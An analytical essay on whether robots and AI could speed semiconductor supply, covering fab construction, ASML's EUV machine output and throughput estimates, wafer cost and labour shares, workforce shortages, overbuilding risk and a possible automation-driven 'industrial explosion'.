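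The best case for construction robots is that they could let a site run a night shift it could not otherwise staff, which would help even if they worked no faster than people. The 100,000 tool connections look suitable for automation because the same types of joint recur so often. But the pipes and cables run through crowded spaces, and a bad joint in a gas line can be dangerous or spoil wafers. There is no published example of robots substantially shortening the construction of a leading-edge fab, so any estimate of how much they would speed it up is a guess.

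Prefabrication could help sooner. Factories can make cleanroom sections and utility units while crews pour the foundations, rather than afterward. Prefabrication also moves work into factories, where robots are easier to use. McKinsey warns that the method complicates logistics and quality control, and says it works best if the builder adopts it early and uses the same design for several projects. A company with 20 fabs under way is well placed to do that.

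McKinsey reports that on a recent fab project, a central system for tracking progress and risks helped cut the schedule by eight weeks, about 8% of a 24-month construction period. AI could shorten schedules further by comparing thousands of possible work sequences and updating the plan whenever a delivery is late. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* proposes testing a digital model of the plant before construction starts, so that engineers find a misplaced pipe before anyone installs it. These tools prevent waiting and rework, so they would save the most time on badly coordinated projects and much less in Taiwan.

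AI could write a permit application in days, but officials would still have to review it and the public would have a right to object. Changing the rules would probably save more time. VerWey describes a flexible air permit that let Intel make 150 to 200 changes at a fab in Oregon without a separate approval for each, as long as total emissions stayed below an agreed limit. The permit saved hundreds of business days.

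Test wafers set a minimum time for starting up a fab, as they do for improving yield. Nothing done on the building site can fix late delivery of machines. TSMC said in July 2026 that it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion because it plans with its toolmakers well in advance. But a company that suddenly learned to build a cleanroom in a year would need its tools earlier than the delivery dates it had arranged.

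The effect of faster building on chip supply depends on which of these limits restricts the number of new fabs. If experienced crews are the scarcest input, halving the building time lets the same crews finish twice as many fabs a year, and capacity can grow faster for as long as they keep up that rate. If money or machines are the limit, faster building only makes each fab open earlier. With leading-edge capacity growing at 14% a year, opening every fab a year earlier would make capacity 14% higher at any given date, but capacity would still grow at 14% a year.

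## How fast chipmaking machines can be produced

A chipmaker that finishes a building early still has to wait for the machines. Chipmakers usually order equipment 18 months to two years ahead, according to The Korea Times' *Securing equipment emerges as new variable for Korea's chip expansion plans* (2026). ASML's EUV lithography machine is the hardest to get. In October 2026, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that raising output by 30% in 2027 and by another 30% in 2028 would still not meet demand.

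### How an EUV machine works

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The best older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light of 193 nanometres, which cannot print such fine patterns in one exposure. But air and glass absorb EUV light, so an EUV machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors instead of lenses. It prints one layer like this:

1. The light source releases tiny droplets of molten tin. A laser hits each droplet three times. The first two hits spread it into the right shape, and the third makes it so hot that it gives off EUV light.
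2. Mirrors collect the light and direct it onto the mask.
3. More mirrors shrink the pattern and project it onto the wafer.
4. The mask and the wafer sit on separate moving stages, which race in opposite directions while the light scans an area of 26 by 33 mm. The wafer then shifts, and the machine scans the next area until it has covered the whole wafer.

Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick. Even a very good mirror absorbs about 30% of the light, so less than 3% is left after ten reflections. This loss makes the power of the light source very important, because a brighter source exposes each area in less time.

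Patel says the stages accelerate at about nine times the force of gravity, yet each layer of the chip must line up with the one below to within about three nanometres. Errors in the different parts add up, so most parts have to be accurate to within one nanometre.

### How ASML builds one

The light source comes from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, and the mask stage from Wilton, Connecticut. The wafer stage and the optics come from Europe, and the German company Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors. ASML assembles and tests the machine in the Netherlands. Workers then take it apart, fly the pieces to the customer's fab, rebuild it and test it again. Patel says the process takes many months.

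Jacobs points out in *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year* that a single missing part can stall final assembly. Patel puts the number of suppliers at more than 10,000, any of which could deliver a part late.

### How many machines a gigawatt of AI chips needs

In March 2026 Patel estimated how many EUV machines it takes to make one gigawatt of AI chips, using Nvidia's Rubin as an example. A gigawatt of Rubin needs about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic, 6,000 of 5-nanometre logic and 170,000 of memory. Each 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, so those wafers need about 1.1 million exposures. The 5-nanometre and memory wafers bring Patel's total to about 2 million exposures.

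Patel does not break down the other 900,000 exposures. If a 5-nanometre wafer also takes 20, these wafers account for 120,000, which leaves between four and five for each memory wafer.

Patel assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

exposures per machine per year = 75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000

machines per gigawatt = 2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4

Patel rounds this up to 3.5 machines. They last for many years, so 3.5 of them can make a gigawatt of chips every year. Patel estimates that they cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre and its chips cost about $50 billion. AI companies could therefore pay far more for EUV machines if that would get them more machines.

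Patel expects chipmakers to have about 700 machines by the end of 2030. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, these could make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants a gigawatt a week, which would take about a quarter of the machines.

The weakest number in this estimate is probably the 75 wafers an hour. ASML rates its current model at 230, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), and a model due in early 2027 at 260. If chipmakers actually reached those rates, a gigawatt would take far fewer machines:

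| Average wafers per hour | Exposures per machine per year | Machines per gigawatt | Gigawatts a year from 700 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.59 million | 3.4 | 207 |
| 100 | 0.79 million | 2.5 | 276 |
| 150 | 1.18 million | 1.7 | 414 |
| 230 | 1.81 million | 1.1 | 635 |

Past production suggests that EUV machines really average much closer to 75 wafers an hour than 230. Epoch AI estimates that the world made 3.8 million 3- and 5-nanometre wafers in 2025. At 20 exposures each, they needed 76 million exposures. Patel says chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV machines by early 2026. At 230 wafers an hour, 250 machines could have made 453 million exposures. The remaining exposures would have been enough for about 82 million memory wafers at 4.6 exposures each, but SEMI puts the capacity of the world's memory fabs at only about 49 million wafers a year. At 75 wafers an hour, the remaining exposures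 would have been enough for about 16 million memory wafers, which is plausible.

The ratings are so much higher partly because they assume a fairly small dose of light, and many layers need more. Older machines are also slower. But the average should rise as new machines arrive. Patel left this increase out to keep the calculation simple. If the average reached 100 by 2030, the 700 machines could make about 276 gigawatts of chips a year.

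Chip designs will also change, which could raise or lower the number of EUV machines needed for a given amount of compute. Newer processes use EUV for more layers. If a logic wafer took 25 exposures instead of 20 and a memory wafer took six, a gigawatt would need more than four machines rather than 3.5. But each generation of chips also does more computing with the same power. If a new design did twice as many operations per watt and used the same number of wafers, 3.5 machines would supply twice as much compute.

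### What ASML plans to build

ASML (2026) expects to ship about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, up from 44 in 2025. It plans to raise capacity by 30% in 2027, to about 85 machines, and said in July that it was looking into another 30% increase for 2028, to about 110. ASML has published no target for later years, so this table assumes that output stays at 110. The table starts from 275 machines, the middle of Patel's range.

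| Year | Machines shipped | Machines in fabs at year end | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 340 | 24% |
| 2027 | 85 | 425 | 25% |
| 2028 | 110 | 535 | 26% |
| 2029 | 110 | 645 | 21% |
| 2030 | 110 | 755 | 17% |

With 755 machines, Patel's method gives 216 gigawatts a year. If ASML instead kept raising output by 30% a year after 2028, chipmakers would have about 864 machines at the end of 2030, enough for 247 gigawatts a year. ASML's newer plans raise the original estimate by 8% to 24%, which is less than the uncertainty about wafers per hour.

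The number of machines grows by about 25% a year until 2028, faster than the 14% that SEMI forecast for leading-edge wafer capacity. Not all of the extra machines will produce extra wafers, because logic wafers are getting more EUV layers and memory makers are using single EUV exposures for layers that used to take several DUV ones. The table also shows that growth slows if ASML's output stays steady. To keep the number of machines growing by 25% a year, ASML has to build 25% more machines each year than the year before.

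Counting machines understates the growth in one way. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, said in July that the 30% increase in 2027 would add about 45% more wafer capacity than in 2026, because the newer models are faster (Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the earnings call). The average machine shipped in 2027 would therefore be about 12% faster than in 2026.

Chipmakers can also upgrade the machines they already have. In a video interview published by ASML (2026), Dassen says many of the upgrades are mostly software, so they take up little machine time and raise output immediately. A 5% gain on all 340 machines in place at the end of 2026 would add as much output as 17 new machines, a fifth of the number ASML plans to ship in 2027. Making the machines more reliable would also raise output.

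In October, Dassen said that planned output in 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, and ASML is looking for ways to produce more than 110 machines in 2028. Customers have begun asking for machines for 2029 and even 2030. The Korea Times reports that ASML is not yet taking those orders while it works out whether the customers will be ready and how much it can deliver. Korean industry officials told the newspaper that a bottleneck could develop if demand stays strong beyond 2030.

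### Mirrors, assembly space or caution

Patel thinks ASML's suppliers are the main obstacle, especially Zeiss. Patel guesses that fewer than 1,000 people at Zeiss work on the machines' optics, and they are so specialised that the company can't quickly train more. Patel counts about 18 mirrors in each machine, so making 65 machines a year takes about 1,200 mirrors, and making 110 takes about 2,000. Those are large numbers for a workshop where a tiny flaw in the coating or curve can spoil a mirror. In March Patel expected ASML to reach only a little over 100 machines a year by 2030, even if its suppliers expanded very aggressively.

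Four months later, ASML was considering 110 machines for 2028. Fouquet said on the July call that ASML could reach this number in its existing buildings. The company assembles its machines in separate cleanroom bays. It is moving out the prototypes and research machines that occupy some of the bays, and shortening the time each new machine spends in one. Dassen said ASML and its suppliers had already invested heavily in the parts that take longest to make, and now had to get the most out of that spending.

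In 2022, ASML planned to be able to build 90 EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026, according to Evertiq's *ASLM plans to adjust capacity to meet future demand*. It shipped 44 in 2025. If its suppliers had prepared for close to 90 a year, they had spare capacity when demand picked up.

A recent problem with DUV machines fits Patel's view better. In 2025 ASML told Zeiss to prepare for far fewer immersion machines, the most advanced DUV type, than customers turned out to want, so shipments were low in the first half of 2026. ASML expected to catch up in the second half and ship about 130 for the year, as many as in 2025. A shortage of optics can therefore hold ASML back for months, but Zeiss seems able to return fairly quickly to a previous level of output.

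Both accounts could be right at different levels of output. Up to about 90 machines a year, ASML is mostly using capacity that it and its suppliers planned long ago, so its own assembly bays may well limit output. Beyond that, Zeiss would have to make more EUV mirrors than it ever has, and Patel's worry about specialists becomes much more serious. ASML's October warning did not specify which part of the chain would fall short, so it doesn't settle the question.

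Caution also limits production. Patel says companies throughout the supply chain tend to plan for less than their customers ask for because they have lived through booms and busts before. A company equipped for 90 machines a year would have used only half its capacity in 2025. Long-term commitments from customers and higher prices would reduce this risk. ASML has agreed new prices with its main customers, though Tom's Hardware reports that the full effect will not show until 2028.

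To add space for the longer term, ASML began building a campus in Eindhoven in September. It will have a "Flow Factory", which ASML says will let it assemble machines faster (CNA's *ASML breaks ground on new manufacturing facilities in major expansion*). The first phase should be complete by 2029. The project faced delays much like those chipmakers face with new fabs, because it needed a rare permit for nitrogen emissions and a bigger connection to the power grid, and three of the nine landowners refused to sell (IO+'s *ASML breaks ground on a 20,000-worker Eindhoven campus*, 2026).

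### What robots and AI could speed up

If assembly space is the limit, faster assembly raises output directly:

machines per year = assembly bays ÷ years each machine spends in a bay

If ASML had 35 bays and each machine spent six and a half months in one, it would finish about 65 machines a year. If testing took up three of those months and AI halved that time, the same bays could produce 84 machines a year, close to the plan for 2027. Testing is a promising use for AI because diagnosing why a new machine is slightly out of alignment is much like tracing a fault in a fab. ASML has not published how long each stage takes, so the size of the gain is unknown.

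The assembly itself would be harder to automate. A robot in a car factory may repeat the same motion every minute, but ASML finishes only one or two EUV machines a week, so the cost of designing a special robot for each job would take a long time to recover. A general-purpose robot that could follow an engineer's instructions would suit this work much better, provided it was precise and clean enough. It could also work through the night, which would help because ASML is short of workers in the Netherlands, according to Jacobs.

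Faster reassembly at the customer's fab would let each machine start work sooner, though it wouldn't change how many machines ASML can ship. If ASML shipped 110 machines a year and chipmakers got each one running three months earlier, about 28 more machines would be in use at any time, but this gain would come only once.

If the supply of mirrors is the limit, faster assembly at ASML would not increase output. Opticians shape a mirror by polishing it, measuring the remaining errors and polishing again. Machines already do much of this, so robot arms would add little. AI could reduce the number of rounds by predicting more accurately how much material each pass will remove. If a mirror needed seven rounds instead of ten, Zeiss could make 43% more mirrors with the same equipment, as long as coating and measuring kept up. These numbers are illustrative, since Zeiss has not published how many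 rounds it needs.

AI could also help the scarce specialists get more done. Software like GlobalFoundries' fault-finding model for new technicians could work for optics too. But Zeiss has made only a few thousand of these mirrors, so there is much less data to learn from than in a fab that processes thousands of wafers a week. Some of the skill may also be manual technique and judgement that nobody has recorded.

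With so many suppliers, one improvement is unlikely to be enough. If ASML doubled its assembly speed and Zeiss doubled its output of mirrors, but Cymer could make only 30% more light sources, ASML could ship only 30% more machines. AI that tracks orders and spots shortages early may therefore be as useful as any robot.

Software for machines already in the fabs avoids most of these problems because it needs no new mirrors or assembly space. It can also reach hundreds of machines within months. However, the power of the light source limits how much software can speed up a machine. Patel says ASML aims to raise that power from 500 to 1,000 watts. If exposure takes half the time a wafer spends in the machine, doubling the light would cut the total time by a quarter and let the machine process a third more wafers. Jacobs expects stronger sources to take years to reach most machines.

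Even doubling ASML's output would take time to substantially raise the number of machines chipmakers have. If automation let ASML ship 220 machines a year in 2029 and 2030 instead of 110, chipmakers would have 975 machines at the end of 2030 instead of 755, or 29% more. Doubling output two years earlier would make a much bigger difference, but there is no sign that robots or AI will be ready by then.

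### Etching, deposition and older lithography machines

A fab can't make chips with EUV machines alone. Patel says a 3-nanometre wafer has about 70 layers of lithography, and about 50 of them use DUV light. The 55,000 logic wafers needed for a gigawatt of Rubin chips require about 2.75 million DUV exposures. ASML plans the same increases for immersion DUV machines as for EUV machines, from about 130 in 2026 to about 170 in 2027 and perhaps 220 in 2028. It warned in October that the supply of immersion machines will fall short too.

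Demand for etching, deposition and other tools has also jumped. By July 2026, TSMC needed 1.9 times as much equipment as it had estimated in late 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months*. Its planned spending for 2026 rose much less, perhaps because many of the extra tools will arrive later.

Etching and deposition tools should be easier to produce in larger numbers than EUV machines. Several companies compete to make them, none needs EUV mirrors, and a large fab buys hundreds of them. Robots are also more useful in a factory that builds the same chamber thousands of times. If EUV machines remain scarce, chipmakers could replace some of them with these tools by using multi-patterning, which prints a fine pattern in several coarser steps with extra etching and deposition in between. This saves EUV exposures but takes more DUV exposures, cleanroom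 space and time, and the extra steps can introduce more defects.

### High-NA EUV

ASML's newest machines, called High-NA, collect light over a wider angle and can print features about 40% smaller than standard EUV machines can, according to Reuters. They cost about twice as much, at $400 million. They could raise output where one High-NA exposure replaces two or more standard ones. But each exposure covers only half the usual area, so a very large AI processor needs two that join up exactly. Fouquet told Reuters that memory makers can adopt the machines more easily because their chips are smaller.

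Intel already uses High-NA machines for some layers of its 18A process (ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product*). Samsung and SK hynix plan to start using them for memory in 2028, and TSMC will wait until at least 2030. ASML expected to ship only four or five of these machines in 2026. High-NA machines are therefore unlikely to ease the shortage of 2027 and 2028, and they also need optics from Zeiss.

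### Going back to older processes

Chipmakers could also make AI processors in older fabs that need little or no EUV. In the March interview, the host Dwarkesh Patel suggested that 7-nanometre fabs might add 50 or 100 gigawatts. Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip, does about 310 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a newer Blackwell chip does only about three times as many. Part of that gain came from better design, which engineers could also apply to 7-nanometre chips.

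Dylan Patel replied that the real gap is far wider than rated speeds suggest. Large AI models run on many chips at once, and moving data between chips is much slower than moving it within one. In one comparison using two Chinese models, Blackwell was about 20 times as fast as the H100's generation, although its rated speed was only two to three times as high. But both generations use essentially the same manufacturing process, so the comparison shows how much chip and network design matter, and some of the design improvements would also work at 7 nanometres. Older chips would still use more power for the same work, and they would need memory, which is already scarce. Patel thinks chipmakers might make them anyway if compute becomes valuable enough.

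### New light sources and Chinese machines

Two American start-ups want to replace the tin droplets with a particle accelerator. xLight is developing a free-electron laser, in which magnets make a beam of fast electrons swerve from side to side and give off EUV light. One laser could supply several lithography machines with more light than they get now. This would help if the light source is what limits production, but the machines would still need their mirrors and stages. Substrate wants to print with X-rays, which have an even shorter wavelength, and to build the whole lithography machine itself. That could avoid ASML's supply chain altogether, but Substrate would have to create a new one and then show that its machines can run day and night in a fab.

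China has the strongest reason to build its own machines, because export controls keep it from buying EUV machines. All of its 7-nanometre production uses DUV machines from ASML. Dylan Patel is confident that China will make DUV machines entirely from its own parts by 2030 and guesses it could build about 100 a year. He also expects China to have working EUV machines by then, but not many. ASML took five to seven years to get from a working EUV machine in the laboratory to mass production in fabs. If China needs as long, its EUV machines will add little to the world's chip supply before the mid-2030s.

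## What fabs cost and how much of the cost is labour

Most of the cost of a new fab is for machines. Exyte estimated in 2025 that a leading-edge fab costs more than $20 billion, including $4 billion to $6 billion for the structure. That leaves at least $14 billion for tools and their installation. If robots did the work that people now do, some of these costs would fall, but how far depends on which workers' wages are counted.

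### The price of a new fab

TSMC's accounts for the end of 2025 show a similar split. The company had paid NT$1.2 trillion for the buildings it owned, including cleanrooms and power systems, and NT$6.2 trillion for its machines. Buildings therefore made up 16% of the total, compared with 20 to 30% in Exyte's estimate. The share is lower partly because a building can outlast several sets of machines. In 2025, when TSMC was opening many new fabs, buildings made up 35% of the cost of the buildings and machines it added. Installation is not listed separately in either set of figures.

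The price of a fab has risen for decades, doubling every four years according to an old rule of thumb called Rock's law. TSMC's Arizona site began in 2020 as a $12 billion project, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*. The $100 billion that TSMC added to its Arizona plans in July 2026 will pay for four or more plants, an average of up to $25 billion each. This comparison is rough because the newer fabs may be larger.

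A fair comparison of fab costs holds capacity constant. In January 2026, TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said that capacity for 1,000 wafers a month costs substantially more for the 2-nanometre process than for 3-nanometre, and will cost even more for the next generation, A14 (TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026)). He attributed the increase to more expensive tools and more complex processes. Capacity therefore grows more slowly than spending. If the same capacity costs 20% more in the next generation, a 50% larger budget buys only 25% more capacity.

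Budgets are still growing very fast. TSMC spent $101 billion on capital investment from 2023 to 2025. In July 2026 it raised its 2026 budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion, with 70 to 80% of that for advanced processes. It left the budget unchanged in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). For 2027, analysts expect about $75 billion on average, and SMM reports forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS.

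Memory makers are spending more too. SEMI expects them to spend 29% more on equipment in 2026, and Micron's new site in New York State is a $100 billion project that will take decades to complete.

### Why American wafers cost only a little more

A fab's structure costs about twice as much to build in the United States as in Taiwan, while the equipment costs about the same, according to Exyte's figures in Tom's Hardware. If an American fab costs $20 billion, including $5 billion for the structure, the same fab in Taiwan would cost $17.5 billion, making the American one 14% more expensive.

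The gap is even smaller for a finished wafer. Companies spread the cost of buildings and machines over the years they expect to use them, and each year's portion is called depreciation. Buildings made up only 11% of TSMC's depreciation in 2025. If they had all cost twice as much, TSMC's production costs would have been 4 to 5% higher. This is consistent with TechInsights' *TSMC'S True Cost* (2025), which uses a detailed model of tools and process steps to estimate that a wafer costs TSMC less than 10% more to process in Arizona than in Taiwan.

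TSMC's guidance implies a larger gap, at least for now. The company expects its new fabs abroad to lower its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later. If those fabs brought in 10% of revenue, a loss of two to three points would put their margin 20 to 30 points below that of the fabs in Taiwan, a much bigger difference than 10% higher costs would produce. Much of the difference probably comes from the ramp-up, when a fab already bears the cost of its machines but makes few wafers.

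### How much of a wafer's cost is wages

TSMC's production costs in 2025 came to NT$1,528 billion, or about $49 billion:

| Cost | NT$ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation of machines and buildings | 638 | 42% |
| Production staff | 236 | 15% |
| Materials, energy, spare parts and everything else | 654 | 43% |

The accounts do not break down the last row any further. They also cover the whole company, including packaging and fabs that make much older kinds of chip.

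TechInsights gave a much lower figure in March 2025, putting labour at less than 2% of the cost of a wafer and equipment at well over two-thirds. Part of the gap may come from TSMC's profit-sharing bonuses, which came to NT$103 billion in 2025. Without them, labour's share of production costs would be about 12%. Depreciation may explain some of the gap too. TSMC had written off 77% of the purchase price of its machines by the end of 2025, so wafers from its older fabs carry little depreciation. If depreciation made up two-thirds of the cost, as it might in a new fab, and the other costs kept their proportions, labour would come to about 9%. The rest of the gap probably comes from which employees TechInsights counts.

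Samsung is aiming for 50,000 wafer starts a month at its new fab in Taylor, Texas, and expects to create 3,500 jobs there, according to Tom's Hardware's *US chip fabs face massive 157,000 worker shortfall* (September 2026). If each employee costs $150,000 a year, labour adds $875 to the cost of each wafer, or about 9% of the total if a wafer costs $10,000 to make. A labour share of around 10% therefore seems more realistic for a new leading-edge fab than 2%.

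### What free labour would save

Suppose labour is a share s of the cost of a wafer, and robots reduce the cost of that labour to zero. The same budget then buys more wafers:

wafers after ÷ wafers before = 1 ÷ (1 − s)

If labour is 10% of the cost and automation removes all of it, the same budget buys 11% more capacity. With TechInsights' figure of 2% it buys 2% more, and with the 15% from TSMC's accounts it buys 18% more. None of these gains would change the growth of compute very much, since 11% is less than one year of growth in leading-edge capacity.

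But this counts only the wages that the chipmaker pays. The price of an etching tool also includes the wages of the people who built it, and the price of its pumps includes the wages of the pump maker's staff. Economists call this embodied labour. It is fairly easy to estimate for the building. Exyte's figure of 30 to 40 million hours of work, at an assumed $60 an hour, comes to about $2.1 billion, or some 40% of a $5 billion structure, not counting the labour that went into making the steel and concrete.

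Embodied labour in the machines is harder to count because thousands of suppliers contribute to them. As an illustration, suppose that wages somewhere along the chain account for 40% of what machines and buildings cost, and 30% of the cost of materials and energy:

| Cost | Share of wafer cost | Wages within it | Contribution to total labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production staff | 15% | 100% | 15% |
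| Machines and buildings | 42% | 40% | 17% |
| Materials, energy and the rest | 43% | 30% | 13% |
| Total | 100% | | 45% |

If all of this labour became free, the same budget would buy 82% more wafers, compared with 18% if only the fab's own staff cost nothing. The 40% and 30% are guesses, but not extreme ones, since wages make up more than half of all income in most rich countries. Full automation could therefore save several times a fab's payroll if it also reached the toolmakers, mines and building sites.

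If robots cost 30% as much as the people they replace, rather than nothing, the gain falls from 18% to 12% inside the fab and from 82% to 46% along the whole chain.

Chipmakers might also wait a long time for the larger saving. Their depreciation comes from machines they have already bought, so cheaper toolmaking helps only as they buy new ones. Toolmakers also have little reason to pass on savings when their machines are scarce. ASML cannot meet demand for its EUV machines, so if its assembly costs fell, its profits would probably rise before its prices dropped.

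### When a missing technician stops a machine

A shortage of workers can cost a chipmaker far more than those workers' wages would. TSMC's fabs ran at 96.6% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (S&P Global, 2026), so they had almost no spare capacity to make up for lost machine time.

A fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month, each with 20 EUV exposures, needs about 20 EUV machines by Patel's estimate of their throughput. If these machines are the fab's bottleneck and one stands idle for a day, the fab loses about 82 wafers of output. At $20,000 each, that is $1.6 million in sales, or about 11 years of pay for a technician who costs $150,000 a year. Hiring one more technician would be well worth the money if it prevented one such day a year. A robot that did the same would be worth buying even if it cost more than the technician.

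C.C. Wei's account of how TSMC uses AI suggests the same order of priorities. In January 2026 he said AI had helped TSMC's fabs become more productive, and described a gain of 1 or 2% as free to the company. If that meant 2% more output, it would have been worth about NT$76 billion in sales at 2025 prices, a third of what TSMC spent on all its production staff that year.

The wage share is therefore a poor predictor of how much output robots could add. If a fab can hire everyone it needs, robots save it perhaps 10% of its costs and add few wafers. If it is short of workers, robots could increase output immediately, but only up to the capacity of its machines.

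### How large is the shortage?

In the largest recent forecast for the United States, McKinsey and the SEMI Foundation, the charitable arm of the industry association, expect up to 157,000 chip industry jobs to remain unfilled by 2030. According to Tom's Hardware, McKinsey also found that 73% of chip companies struggle to fill engineering jobs and that only 3% of American engineering graduates go into the industry.

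At the staffing level of Samsung's Texas fab, 157,000 people could run about 45 large fabs. The United States will open far fewer than that by 2030, so most of the missing workers must be needed elsewhere in the industry or to replace people who leave. Forecasts of this kind usually compare the jobs companies plan to offer with the number of people likely to qualify for them. They are better read as warnings about present trends than as predictions, because companies that cannot find staff tend to raise pay, train more people or change their plans.

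Chipmakers have time to train technicians. Short courses for entry-level jobs take eight to ten weeks, and a two-year college degree is enough for many technician roles. A new fab takes two to three years to build, so people who start training when construction begins could qualify before it opens. Engineers take longer to train, but if the industry attracted 4% of engineering graduates instead of 3%, it would get a third more of them. It could also recruit from the rest of the technology sector, which cut more than 40,000 jobs in the first half of 2026.

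A college can teach someone to replace a valve, but experience is much harder to supply. TSMC's first Arizona fab was delayed because too few people had the skills to install its equipment. Software like GlobalFoundries' fault-finding model could pass on some of what experienced technicians know.

Construction has a similar problem. Soon after the US Congress approved subsidies for chipmaking in 2022, McKinsey said the country had not built fabs on a large scale for more than 20 years. Few builders had the necessary experience, and chipmakers had to compete with housebuilders and other industries for electricians. McKinsey gave no figure for the shortfall. Crews in Arizona have since gained some of that experience by moving from one TSMC fab to the next.

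Taiwan has far more experienced people, but it is short of workers too. In June 2026, the head of TSMC said the company's biggest shortage was talent, according to AsiaOne's *TSMC boss frets about shortages of talent, water in Taiwan* (2026). The island's chip industry has long complained of "five shortages", which also include water, power and land. Robots could make up for missing workers, but they would not ease the water shortage and would use some power.

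### Money and the fear of a glut

Lack of money does not currently limit TSMC's expansion. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC generated NT$783 billion in cash from its operations, spent NT$496 billion on capital investment and paid NT$156 billion in dividends. It ended the quarter with $110 billion in cash and securities. In 2025 it borrowed in Taiwan at only 1.5 to 2.1% interest. The balance of customers' advance payments to reserve capacity fell by a third that year, so TSMC evidently did not need more of this money to expand.

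Memory makers are doing even better. Wei told analysts in July that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, and in October Samsung forecast that its third-quarter operating profit would be more than 780% higher than a year earlier. Weaker companies are not doing as well. Intel, for example, has delayed its project in Ohio.

Fear of building too much is a bigger obstacle to new fabs than a lack of technicians, as the last slump in memory shows. Prices collapsed in 2022 and 2023, and Samsung, SK hynix and Micron all cut production. SK hynix also cut its 2023 investment by more than half. McKinsey noted around that time that several chip companies were slowing their investment despite expecting strong long-term demand. Had memory makers started more fabs in 2023, those fabs would have opened in 2025 or 2026, when AI companies were buying all the memory they could get.

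This caution may be justified. Suppose a memory maker produces 100,000 wafers a month, sells them for $20,000 each and spends $10,000 making each one. If it adds 10,000 wafers a month and the extra supply lowers the market price by 5%, to $19,000, the new wafers bring in $90 million a month in profit, but the company loses $100 million a month on the wafers it was already selling. Its profit falls by $10 million a month even if it sells every wafer.

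For a chipmaker whose prices stay steady, the risk is unused capacity. Suppose that $6,000 of the $10,000 pays for machines and buildings, which cost the same whether they run or not, and $4,000 pays for things the fab buys only when it makes a wafer. Each wafer sold then brings in $16,000 towards the fixed costs, so new capacity pays for itself if the fab uses at least 38% of it (6,000 ÷ 16,000). This low threshold suggests that a company in TSMC's position could afford to build quite aggressively. But the calculation covers the whole life of the machines, and demand for AI chips ten years from now is very hard to predict.

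In January, Wei admitted to being "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real and said that careless investment would be a disaster for TSMC. Wei spent months questioning cloud companies about their plans and checking their finances. Six months later, TSMC raised its budget by another $8 billion. At the groundbreaking for the company's fifth Arizona fab, Wei joked that there were no more wafers to share with customers.

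Investors still worry about a reversal. Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, said in October that chipmakers would quickly be affected if higher borrowing costs or slower development of new AI models led their biggest customers to slow their spending (The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026)).

Cheaper labour would do little to remove this fear. If automation cut both kinds of cost in the example by 10%, the fab would have to use 33% of its new capacity instead of 38%. That would matter only to a company already close to building. Robots could also make a slump slightly worse for their owners, because a fab can stop hiring and cut bonuses when demand falls, but it has already paid for its robots.

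## How fast production could grow if robots built robots and factories

Cheap robot labour would do the most for chip supply if it reached every company that contributes to a fab, including the companies that make robots. Industry could then add workers by manufacturing them. Some researchers expect this to set off an "industrial explosion", in which automated industry keeps enlarging itself:

1. Robots mine materials, make machines and assemble more robots.
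2. The new robots build and run more factories, including fabs.
3. The fabs make chips for AI systems, which control the robots and design better ones.

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, says chip production probably has the longest delays of any part of this loop. Training a new AI model takes about three months, while building a chip factory takes years.

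SEMI forecast that leading-edge wafer capacity would grow 14% a year, which would double it in a little over five years. Most estimates of the doubling time for a fully automated economy are around one year.

### Better-directed people, then robots

Growth could speed up before robots can do all the work. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the organisation calls a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar imagine manual workers wearing phones or other sensors while AI watches their work and advises them. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. If AI brought everyone up to the level of the best workers at top firms, and office workers displaced by AI doubled the manual workforce, output would be 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 times as high. Davidson and Hadshar round this to a one-time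 gain of about tenfold.

That seems too high for most factories. The factors overlap, since good firms are productive partly because they have good workers. Twice as many workers would often need twice as many machines. A leading-edge fab has far less to gain because its machines already run nearly all the time. In the earlier example, even perfect utilisation and yield added only 36%. Building sites probably have more slack.

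For the next stage, in which robots replace the workers, Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways. One compares what factories own with what they produce. In 2022, American manufacturers had $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment and added $2.6 trillion of value to the materials they bought:

doubling time = value of capital ÷ value added per year = 5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

This assumes that all the added value becomes new capital, although about half of it now pays for labour. Davidson and Hadshar think that running factories day and night would more than make up for the cost of robot labour. They then guess that very capable AI managers could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

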